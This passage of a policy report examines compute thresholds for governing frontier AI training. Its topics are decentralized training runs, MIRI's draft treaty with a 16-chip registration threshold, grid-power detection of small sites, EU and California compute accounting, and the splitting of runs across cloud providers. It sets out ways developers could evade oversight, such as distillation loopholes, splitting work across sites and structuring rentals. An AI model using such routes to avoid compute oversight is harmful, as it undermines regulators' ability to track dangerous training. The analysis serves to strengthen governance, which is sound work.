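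Epoch AI uses older projects to judge whether volunteers could supply that much compute. Folding@home, which simulated proteins on volunteers' computers, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 OP/s, enough for 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days if every operation counted toward training. Kryś and colleagues caution that protein simulation is very different from AI training. Bitcoin, which pays its participants, has attracted about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy an AI site of about a gigawatt, enough for 3 × 10^27 FLOP. By these comparisons, a popular volunteer project could reach 10^25 FLOP, but 10^26 would probably require paying participants well.

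### When nobody owns the whole run

A single Covenant peer has the capacity of about 20 H100s. To register it as a site, a government would have to lower the American threshold about 5,000-fold, close to the 16-chip registration threshold in a draft treaty. The government would then have to visit or question a very large number of owners who are not involved in frontier AI.

Finding out that such a run exists is much easier, because a project that wants strangers to join has to advertise. Prime Intellect showed INTELLECT-1's progress on a public web page, and the peers in Covenant AI's run recorded on a blockchain where they stored their updates. Anyone can calculate the compute from the published settings, as above. An official could therefore establish that a run had passed 10^25 FLOP without the participants' help, provided the project stayed open.

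Even that calculation fails for a project organized like Teutonic. According to TAO Daily, Teutonic turns each update into a competition and rewards whoever lowers the model's loss the most, regardless of hardware or method. A contributor might have used eight chips or eight thousand, and the losing attempts use compute too. Nobody involved knows the total, so there is no figure to compare with a per-run threshold.

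Kryś and colleagues warn that a network without a central authority could leave a government with no one to hold accountable and no way to shut down a training run. Lidin and colleagues can say only that at least 70 peers contributed to their run, because identities on the blockchain can change hands. Removing a few peers would have done little to stop the run, because replacements were already waiting.

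But every large run so far has depended on particular companies. Prime Intellect approved INTELLECT-1's contributors and ran the cluster that trained INTELLECT-2. Covenant AI designed the Covenant-72B run and wrote its software, the validator chose which updates counted, and every peer exchanged updates through storage at one American company, Cloudflare. A government could have required a report from Covenant AI or asked Cloudflare to close the accounts. The network survived Covenant AI's departure, which suggests that an order against the company would not have ended the network for good. Without that team, however, it has so far released a model with a seventh as many parameters as Covenant-72B.

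## A draft treaty that would register clusters of 16 chips

In November 2025, researchers at MIRI, the nonprofit that had commented on the 2024 American proposal, published a draft international agreement. It would require governments to register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. This threshold is about 1/6,300 of the one in the American order, low enough to cover a single participant in the Covenant-72B run.

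*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the threshold as part of a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues believe that such an AI, built with today's methods, could cause human extinction, and argue that even a 10% chance of this justifies a halt that might last decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government is worried enough to agree to this now, and suggest starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information about AI hardware.

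### Limits on training runs

The agreement combines the site threshold with several run thresholds:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the run's size in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the training facility must both approve the run in writing.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal. For further training of models that existed before the agreement, the limit is 10^23 FLOP.

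The ban would stop nearly all frontier training. Training Llama 3 took 38 times the compute limit, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded it by mid-2025. The ban would let people keep using those models but not train new ones above the limit.

INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B fall between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so inspectors could in principle have approved them, but it is hard to see how, because neither run had a single training facility to inspect. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement also lists distributed and decentralized training among the research that the coalition would restrict, so developers would no longer be free to improve methods like DiLoCo.

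### When chips count as one cluster

Registration applies to any "covered chip cluster", which has more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

1. They are "physically co-located". Three servers with eight H100s each form a covered cluster if they stand in the same building, even if no cable connects them.
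2. They are "networked to perform workloads together". Distance and link speed don't matter, so two sites that train one model are one cluster.
3. The bandwidth between separate servers adds up to more than 25 Gbit/s. This condition applies whatever the owner uses the chips for.

The American order covered only machines that shared a data center and had fast links. Under MIRI's definition, either condition is enough. The second condition also closes the gap that the American proposal of 2024 left for slow links.

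The second condition is hard to enforce because it depends on how the owner uses the chips. An inspector can count the chips in a room and measure the cable that leaves it, but can't tell from either whether the chips are helping to train a model somewhere else. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that "forbidden things aren’t necessarily enforceable", because somebody caught with one small site could deny that it was part of a larger operation.

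The limit on link speed is easier to check. MIRI chose 25 Gbit/s because it is slower than the links between AI servers but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data center, so ordinary people would not exceed it by accident. The limit is a twelfth of the speed in the 2024 American proposal. The definition adds up bandwidth, so a company couldn't avoid the limit by running several slower circuits in parallel. But the draft doesn't specify whether to add up the links of one site or of a whole network. If the whole network counts, 26 sites with 1 Gbit/s each would exceed the limit.

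Google's results suggest that this condition would do little to restrict low-communication training, which can use slower links. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, reaches the same conclusion for all but the smallest sites and adds that nobody can enforce a limit on link speed when the hardware is sold.

### What registration would involve

Governments would have 120 days to find their covered clusters and move them into facilities that inspectors can visit. They would then give the coalition's technical body a register listing the chips' location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers, and how the chips are connected. They would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Moving AI chips would require approval, with 14 days' notice. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction.

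Owners would keep their chips, and large data centers could stay where they are. A small cluster might have to move into a larger data center, where its owner would use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. The agreement would forbid governments from breaking up clusters to bring them below the threshold. Governments would also have to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, to detect new clusters assembled from loose chips.

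*Article V Chip Consolidation*, a parallel draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same 16-chip threshold. It puts an international agency in charge of verification, whereas in Scher and colleagues' version the technical body answers to the United States and China, and either can veto its decisions.

### How much a 16-chip site can do

A site at the threshold is very slow by the standards of frontier training. With 16 H100s at 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic:

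16 × 10^15 OP/s × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP per year

A run of 10^24 FLOP therefore takes five site-years, such as one site running for five years or five sites running for one. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization, which they call "realistic but optimistic" and under which the site would be two and a half times as fast.

| Size of run | Site-years, 16-bit at 40% utilization | Site-years, 8-bit at 50% utilization |
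|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (approval needed above this) | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10^24 FLOP (illegal above this) | 5 years | 2 years |
| 10^25 FLOP (European threshold) | 50 years | 20 years |
| 10^26 FLOP (American threshold of 2023) | 500 years | 200 years |

The first two rows explain much of the choice of 16 chips. A hobbyist or small laboratory could reach 10^22 FLOP on unregistered hardware in a week or two, but reaching the banned level would take years. Together, the site threshold and the limits on runs are meant to make an illegal run at one unregistered site too slow to be worth attempting.

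The last two rows show how many sites a large run would need if dividing the work carried no penalty. In practice, quality falls as the number of replicas grows, so the true numbers are higher. Rahman's modeling suggests that large runs would remain possible even from sites below this threshold, at steeply rising cost. The details are uncertain because Rahman fitted the main efficiency estimates to experiments with at most 16 replicas and 16 billion parameters, and extrapolated them to as many as 250 times more replicas. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP much less so.

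### Why the limit covers memory as well as speed

Until April 2026, the definition measured clusters only by their speed. MIRI then added a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s, and left the 25 Gbit/s limit unchanged.

Memory matters because every replica in DiLoCo and similar methods has to hold the whole model. Some chips have much more memory for their speed than an H100, so two clusters of equal speed can hold models of very different sizes. Rahman estimates that a site just under the speed limit could hold a model of up to 240 billion parameters, and that the memory limit reduces this to about 91 billion.

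A developer can still put any amount of compute into a model of that size by training it on more data, but with diminishing returns. A common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of compute is to use about 20 tokens of data per parameter. For the largest model that fits, this gives

6 × 91 billion × (20 × 91 billion) ≈ 10^24 FLOP

The agreement's ban happens to begin at runs of this size. The memory limit therefore has little effect on legal runs, but it hinders illegal runs more as they get larger. With 10^26 FLOP, the same rule suggests a model of about 900 billion parameters. A developer restricted to 91 billion would have to train on some 180 trillion tokens, twelve times as many as Meta used for Llama 3, and would still get a worse model than the compute could have produced. The limit is even tighter for mixture-of-experts models, because a site has to store all their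 parameters.

Estimates of how much the limit would hinder an illegal run differ. MIRI first wrote that it would nearly double the cost of frontier-scale training and require five times as many sites. Rahman's paper, a month later, also gives five times as many sites, but a cost increase of roughly 50% for a model of 10^25 FLOP. Parshall, using a modified version of Rahman's simulator and assuming faster links, found that the memory limit raises the number of 16-chip sites for a two-year run only from 13 to 15 at 10^25 FLOP, but from 131 to 298 at 10^26 and from 1,313 to almost 34,000 at 10^27. This pattern fits the calculation above, in which a run of 10^25 FLOP is not yet far out of balance. In all three analyses, the limit makes illegal training harder but does not prevent it.

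Rahman expects the memory limit to burden few legitimate owners. A workstation with four to eight chips and a standard server with eight H100s (640 gigabytes) are both below it. Rahman also exempts rendering farms, which film studios use to produce images, because their graphics cards have a different type of memory from AI chips. But the agreement's text refers to "accelerator memory" of any type, and it allows hardware to count as AI chips if people can effectively repurpose it. If graphics cards count, 54 cards with 24 gigabytes each would exceed the limit.

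The burden also grows as chips improve. Nvidia's GH200 is as fast as an H100 but has up to 144 gigabytes of memory, so nine of them can exceed the memory limit at little more than half the allowed speed. MIRI describes 16 H100s as about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. A laboratory that bought one standard server with eight B200s would have to register it, because that server alone exceeds the speed limit.

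### Finding a site by its electricity

Scher and colleagues consider sites of 100,000 chips easy to locate and sites of 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. For small sites, they rely on sales records, interviews with technicians, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

Parshall's paper, published in November 2026, examines whether the electricity grid could help. A server with eight H100s has a rated power of 10.2 kW, including its processors and fans, and in practice training uses about 80% of that, or roughly 1 kW per chip. Cooling adds another 30% to 110%, and Parshall assumes 60%:

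16 × 1 kW × 1.6 ≈ 26 kW

An average American household uses about 1.2 kW, so the site needs as much electricity as about 20 households. That rules out a normal home connection. A house with such a site would probably also need a second air conditioner running all year.

A site with its own commercial meter would stand out because AI chips train around the clock, which keeps its power use steady. The amount of power alone wouldn't be enough to identify it, since Parshall estimates from a 2018 federal survey that 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings use more than 25 kW on average. Most businesses are busy by day and quiet at night, and their average load is about half their peak. Among 796 buildings with published meter data and an average load above 50 kW, only six typically had an average above 90% of their peak. A national computer model of commercial buildings produced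 almost no buildings like these.

If the share in that sample held for all 943,000 buildings, officials would have about 7,000 to visit. This figure is rough because the sample isn't representative and all its buildings use at least about twice as much as a 16-chip site. Even so, a few thousand visits are manageable, and officials could rule out most of these buildings after one visit.

Utilities already do something similar. Sacramento's utility identified customers who averaged more than 3.8 kW, about a seventh of what a 16-chip site uses, and gave the police lists of them. In British Columbia, the utility BC Hydro searched for cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, at sites that Parshall estimates used 20 to 40 kW each. It compared the power flowing into each part of the grid with the amount recorded by customers' meters there, and reduced theft by more than 80%. This second example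 is less relevant to AI sites, because a site that pays for its electricity creates no difference between the two measurements.

Officials might also look for small sites from further up the grid, without reading every customer's meter. Parshall tested this by adding the recorded power use of AI jobs to measurements from the California Institute of Technology's campus. The software detected a 16-chip site switching on in at least 98% of trials at one building's main connection. It was far less reliable at the supply for the whole campus, which carries about twenty times as much power. False alarms are a bigger obstacle, because the United States has about 200,000 local distribution lines, and one false alarm per line per day would mean six million a month. For now, comparing average and peak load is more practical.

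### How many inspections it would take

If a chip site shares a meter with a much larger business, its electricity use no longer stands out, and inspectors have to visit in person. Parshall assumes officials can recognize any site that accounts for more than a fifth of a customer's electricity. About 235,000 American business sites use enough electricity that a 16-chip site on the same meter could fall below that share.

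Inspectors don't need to find every site in an illegal run. They need to find one that leads them to the others. Suppose 130 of the 235,000 locations contain chips and inspectors choose locations at random. The chance that n visits all miss is

(1 − 130 ÷ 235,000)^n

This falls to 5% after about 5,400 visits, or 2,700 a year if inspectors have two years. Parshall compares the result with the roughly 30,000 workplace inspections that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) carries out each year. The table gives Parshall's estimates for a 95% chance of finding at least one site within two years, without the memory limit:

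| Size of run | 16-chip sites needed | Inspections a year | Inspections a year, worst case for inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 39,966 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 6,748 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 804 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more sites, so the method works worst near the agreement's own limit. Parshall gives no figure for a run of 10^24 FLOP, but on the same assumptions it would need only two sites. To have a 95% chance of finding one of them, inspectors would have to visit more than three-quarters of the 235,000 locations, or about 91,000 a year, three times as many inspections as OSHA conducts. Grid data and random visits could therefore help enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but could hardly enforce a ban that starts at 10^24.

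The estimates are also optimistic because they assume that an inspector who visits the right location always finds the chips, and that officials recognize every site above a fifth of a customer's load. Parshall tested the simplest screen, which flags a lasting rise in monthly electricity use, on 804 real meters. It missed 17% to 26% of the sites it should have caught. Allowing for those misses roughly doubles the number of inspections. More sophisticated methods might do better, but nobody has measured their error rates on a national scale.

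The calculation leaves out sites that generate their own power, and it applies to a government that trusts its country's meters, such as one searching for a private company that is breaking the law at home. It is much less suitable when China or the United States wants to know whether the other's government is hiding a project, because that government could falsify the data. Scher and colleagues consider such mistrust between governments the main reason for verification.

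Another problem is that the sites Parshall counts are the largest size that needs no registration, so a site that an inspector finds may be entirely legal. A university or a small company could own the same equipment. To prove a violation, the inspector would have to show that the chips were working with others elsewhere or had taken part in an illegal run. MIRI hopes that inspections would turn up such evidence. Parshall's figures measure how often inspectors would reach one of the sites, not how often they would expose the run.

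Searching this way also raises a privacy objection, because detailed meter data reveals when people are at work and how they run their businesses. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has sued over the program in Sacramento. Parshall notes that American law protects commercial customers from searches less than households, and that officials can obtain administrative warrants, but leaves the legal question aside. Random inspections would affect even more people who had done nothing wrong. In the example with 130 sites, on average only about three of the 5,400 visits would reach a site in the run.

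### Whether 16 chips is too few

The best argument for a very low threshold is that it makes a large illegal run depend on many people. Somebody has to buy the chips, wire the buildings and repair the servers, and any of them might report it. The agreement would protect whistleblowers. MIRI imagines tens of thousands of sites with technicians visiting each one. That number of sites matches Parshall's estimate for a run of 10^27 FLOP with the memory limit, but a run of 10^26 would need only a few hundred. Parshall expects each site to need about one repair visit a year, so one or two technicians could look after 130 sites. Electricians, internet providers and people who work in the buildings might also notice something, but there would be far fewer potential whistleblowers than MIRI suggests.

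Scher and colleagues also want the threshold to leave a margin for progress in algorithms. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, 16 H100s could do in three years what takes about 430 today, and a threshold that looks too strict now would soon look too lenient. The same argument counts against relying on any fixed threshold. Scher and colleagues accept that, if progress continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous and monitoring would fail within a few years. They therefore want to restrict research as well, because without those restrictions the 16-chip threshold would help only briefly.

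Whether the threshold needs to be as low as 16 chips depends on the limit for training runs. A 64-chip site could reach 10^24 FLOP in 15 months, or in six months on Scher and colleagues' faster assumptions, so a government that wants to enforce their ban has a reason to choose the lower number. They even consider reducing it to eight. That reason doesn't apply to a government that only wants to know about runs of 10^26 FLOP. A critic could argue that 16 chips is far below what anyone needs to stop frontier training, since the largest run of 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take a 16-chip site 2,500 years and a 64-chip site more than 600. Far fewer laboratories would have to register if the threshold were 64 chips.

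The treaty would have considerable drawbacks. Scher and colleagues list the loss of useful AI, the end of the American lead, the risk that inspections leak secrets, the expense for industry and some added risk of authoritarian control. They accept these because they think the alternative is worse. Someone who thinks the danger is much lower, or who expects companies to make advanced AI safe without a halt, would find it hard to justify sending inspectors to university laboratories. The agreement could begin with the largest sites, and Scher and colleagues suggest ten days for those above 100,000 chips and another 30 for those above 10,000. They worry that this would give governments time to hide smaller clusters. Still, the largest sites are the easiest to find, and registering them first would cover a great deal of computing capacity before anyone had to search for clusters as small as 16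 chips.

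## Laws that count the training run

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 are both in force. Under both laws, a developer adds up the operations it used to train a model, wherever the chips are. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 FLOP in California. Neither law sets a threshold for data centers or clusters.

### What each law adds up

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most advanced. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks it could pose to society, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattacks. The Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should generally count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines aren't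 binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

SB 53's shorter definition covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

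| Computation | AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating training data that stays private, including discarded samples | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Training several models and merging or averaging their parameters | Counts | Not mentioned |
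| Training a larger model that then teaches this one | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |

The European total can be well above the estimates outsiders publish. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, notes that these estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run.

The rule on averaged parameters matters most for training across sites. If a developer uses DiLoCo with eight replicas, each trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the replicas count under the guidelines as one model trained with 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, though the developer might argue that they are eight small models. Under California's law, the replicas would most naturally count as parts of the original training run.

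The rule on private data matters for reinforcement learning, in which small sites can generate the answers that a model learns from. In the Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 10^24 for adjusting the model during reinforcement learning. If generating the answers takes 4.5 times as much compute as adjusting the model, as it did for INTELLECT-2, it adds 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is then 1.15 × 10^25, which puts the model over the threshold. Read literally, the guidelines would let the developer leave out the compute used to generate the answers by publishing them.

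Distillation, in which a large "teacher" model helps train a smaller "student", creates a larger gap. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned described how a company could train a teacher above 10^25 FLOP, keep it out of Europe and sell only a student trained with less compute. The Commission's later guidelines still allow this, since the student's total need not include the teacher's training. The total does include the compute the teacher uses to produce private training data, but that is usually far smaller.

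The Commission counts all operations equally, regardless of number format, so its rule avoids the ambiguity between 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic in the American cluster threshold.

### Who counts, and when

In Europe the duty falls on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and offers it in the EU under its own name. A provider has the same duty whether its chips are in Texas or Paris. A model that nobody offers or uses in the EU falls outside the Act, even if its developer trained it there.

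If a group of organizations trains a model together, the European Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, though the group itself may sometimes be the provider. Covenant AI would therefore probably have been the provider of Covenant-72B if it had offered the model in Europe. Training the model took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses as a sign of a general-purpose model, for which the Act has lighter duties. A coordinator would be much harder to identify in a project like Teutonic, where strangers compete to improve a shared model.

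A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of the new version only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If it can't find out or estimate the original's compute, and the original counts as one of the most advanced models, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

Providers must estimate the total compute before pre-training starts. If they expect it to pass 10^25 FLOP, they must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing this. Otherwise, they must keep monitoring the total throughout the model's development. In the notice, providers give the estimate to two significant figures and explain their method. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%, so a company could estimate 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith and send no notice when the true total is 1.04 × 10^25. Under the guidelines, providers can be fined for breaking these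 rules as of August 2, 2026.

California's law reaches fewer developers. According to a summary by another law firm, Steptoe (*California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*), its main duties apply to developers that have trained, or are training, a model above 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A volunteer project is very unlikely to earn that much. The California Legislature acknowledged in the law's text (*California SB 53*, 2025) that models from smaller companies might also become dangerous and require further legislation. As enacted, SB 53 doesn't require notice before a training run, but developers must publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they deploy it.

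### Ten sites or one

The Commission's formula for estimating a run from its hardware is the usual one: chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization. It has no term for location. For a run of 100 days (8.64 million seconds) on 30,000 H100s at 40% utilization:

One site: 30,000 × 8.64 million × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP

Ten sites: 10 × (3,000 × 8.64 million × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP

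The run is above both thresholds in either case, although each of the ten sites has only 3% of the capacity that made a cluster reportable under the American order. If the sites have different chips, the developer uses a weighted average of their speeds. If some sites join for only part of the run, the developer calculates the compute for each period and adds the results. Splitting a run might bring a developer over the threshold sooner, because training with many replicas takes more compute to reach the same quality.

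This also settles a case that the 2024 American proposal left unclear, in which two companies each own one site and train a model together. In Europe, the provider that puts the finished model on the market has to count the operations at both sites.

### What the regulator doesn't learn

The provider reports its training compute to the Commission and explains how it calculated the number. The guidelines don't call for a list of the data centers it used. Without a register of large sites, officials who doubt the number may not know which chip owners could confirm it.

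Outsiders can't easily check a developer's count from the finished model. Replying to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov recalls estimating about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. After Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, Nesov concluded that several of the Opus models were probably below that level. If so, an informed outsider was off by a factor of three or more, a much larger error than Epoch AI expects in its estimates of a site's power.

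The two-week deadline for notice is also long compared with the speed of the largest sites. At 30% utilization, Microsoft's Atlanta site would pass 10^25 FLOP in about six hours. If a developer made its estimate just before starting a run there and took the full two weeks to report it, the run could have reached 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP by then. Developers usually plan large runs months ahead, so the Commission should normally hear much earlier, but it still depends on the developer to report on time.

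### The federal proposals of late 2026

Members of Congress have put forward three proposals to regulate advanced AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in when the government would step in:

| Proposal | Main point of control | Who tests the models |
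|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Independent organizations |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Independent organizations |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or external use | Government evaluators inside the companies |

Hashim and colleagues describe duties that attach to models and their developers. They mention no data center, cluster or FLOP threshold in any of the proposals, so their comparison doesn't show how each text defines the models it covers. The original FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Franklin introduced in July, would have varied its requirements with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A trigger based on developer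 size would not depend on how many sites the company uses.

The SAFE AI draft would do the most to compensate for the lack of a site threshold. Government evaluators inside a company could ask where a run takes place and check the developer's compute count against its records. The draft would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing center, set limits on companies' "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is an obvious input, so CAISI could presumably limit the total for a run or for a whole company. But most of the measures would not start for 18 months, and evaluators can work only in companies that the government already knows about.

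### Fewer operations for the same ability

A run threshold works only as long as the number of operations is a reasonable guide to what a model can do, and that link is getting weaker. Kaplan's figures put most of the Claude models of 2026 under 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. According to backslashN, these figures already count reinforcement learning and other training after pre-training. A law that relied only on a 10^26 FLOP threshold would miss most of the 2026 Claude models.

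Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, draws the same conclusion in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. McCandlish says that relying on this threshold alone left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside regulation. Nesov is less pessimistic. Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its models, and Nesov thinks the strongest, Mythos and Fable, probably took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. If so, the threshold still covers the models that matter most, at least for now.

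It will cover less as algorithms improve. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research in which better algorithms were worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. The American order set its threshold of 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, 38 months ago. At that rate, developers could now match a 10^26 FLOP model of that time with

10^26 ÷ 2^(38/9) ≈ 5 × 10^24 FLOP

which is below even the European threshold.

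Governments can lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law. But if efficiency doubles every nine months, a tenfold cut offsets only about two and a half years of progress, so governments would have to keep lowering the threshold.

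A government can lower a run threshold much more easily than it can lower a site threshold to match. If the run threshold falls from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, a few more companies have to count their training operations, which they can already do. A site needs only about 2,900 H100s and 4 megawatts to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, and if a developer divides the run among ten sites, each needs about 290 H100s. A government that kept lowering its site threshold as the compute needed for training fell would soon have to register ordinary server rooms.

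The other reply is to pair the threshold with tests of what a model can do. The AI Act already allows this. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, and a panel of scientists can alert it to such cases. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it is less capable than its compute suggests. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* similarly recommends using the threshold to identify models that need closer scrutiny.

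Officials can test a model's capabilities only after someone has trained it. Before the training run, they have only forecasts and the planned amount of compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies pace their progress by pre-training loss, which reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that a staff member of METR, an organization that tests AI models, calls this a much better direction than compute alone. Kaplan points out that developers can use pre-training loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A limit based on loss would therefore leave out reinforcement learning, the stage of training that is easiest to spread over many small sites.

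## One customer, several cloud providers

A cloud company can confirm the total a developer reports if the developer rents all its chips from that company. When a developer rents from several companies, each knows only its own share.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days and rents a quarter of the computing power from each of four providers. At 40% utilization, each provider supplies about 8,700 H100s, which perform 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If cloud companies have to report any customer that uses more than 10^26 FLOP, none of the four has to report this developer.

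*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) defines compute structuring as splitting or modifying computing jobs to avoid regulation. A developer can split a run in time, with each provider continuing from the parameters that the last one saved. It can also train one replica at each provider and synchronize them. Kryś and colleagues point out that low-communication methods have made this much easier. A developer that uses four providers only because no single one has enough chips isn't structuring, but the regulator still misses the run.

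### How banks add up cash

The term comes from banking. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and a customer with $18,000 might try to avoid the report by making two deposits of $9,000. Under the *Aggregation* section of the Code of Federal Regulations, all of a bank's domestic branches count as one institution. The bank must also treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person" and that the total paid in or taken out in one business day is more than $10,000.

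FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime agency, gives an example in *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012). Someone deposits $5,000 in cash in a personal account and, later that day, $6,000 in an employer's account. If the bank knows the same person made both deposits, it must report $11,000. Banks presume that companies with the same owner are separate, but add their cash transactions together if the companies are run as one, for example with the same staff and address.

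A bank can do this because it holds all the records, knows its customers and counts everything in dollars over a single day. Someone who deposits $9,000 at each of two banks triggers no report, because neither bank sees the other's records and the rule doesn't require them to compare.

Congress dealt with this by making the splitting itself a crime. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* forbids structuring a transaction "with one or more domestic financial institutions" to evade a report. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. *Appendix G* of a manual from the FFIEC, a council of bank regulators, explains that deposits need not exceed $10,000 at any one bank on any one day to count as structuring.

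The purpose is hard to prove. FFIEC warns banks to look into a customer's history before assuming that deposits of $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday are structuring. Structuring is one of the suspected crimes that banks report to the government most often. When someone uses several banks, nobody has all the records needed to add up the deposits, so the system depends on the banks' suspicions and on the threat of prison.

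The offense came only after banks had begun to report in earnest. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, describe how regulators left the reporting duty unenforced until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to many more reports and also to more evasion by customers. Congress outlawed structuring the next year. (Egan and Heim credit a law of 2001, which only extended the offense.)

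### The cloud proposal of January 2024

The nearest equivalent for cloud computing is a proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would have required American cloud companies to collect every customer's name, address, means of payment, contact details and internet addresses. They would also have had to verify the identity of each foreign customer and of anyone who controlled it or owned at least 25% of it.

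Under a second duty, a provider would have had to report any transaction that it knew "could allow that foreign person to train a large AI model" with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), a law firm, quotes the trigger as transactions that "could result in the training of a large AI model". Under either wording, a provider would have had to report what a customer could do with the chips, even if it didn't know what the customer was doing.

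The Bureau of Industry and Security defined knowledge to include awareness that something was highly probable, and a company could not protect itself by deliberately ignoring the facts. A provider that learned a customer was training the rest of a model elsewhere might therefore have had to report its own share. But the four providers in the example would normally have no way to learn this.

Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* notes that the Commerce Department asked for suggestions of "red flags" that would create a presumption that a customer was training a covered model. Large rentals from several providers at once would be an obvious candidate if providers could find out about them.

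The proposal didn't require providers to verify American customers, and its reports on training covered only foreigners. It also exempted foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies. But the i2Coalition (2024), an industry group, objected that a provider can't reliably identify its foreign customers without collecting data on all of them. The objection is correct, since the proposal itself required providers to collect that data from every customer.

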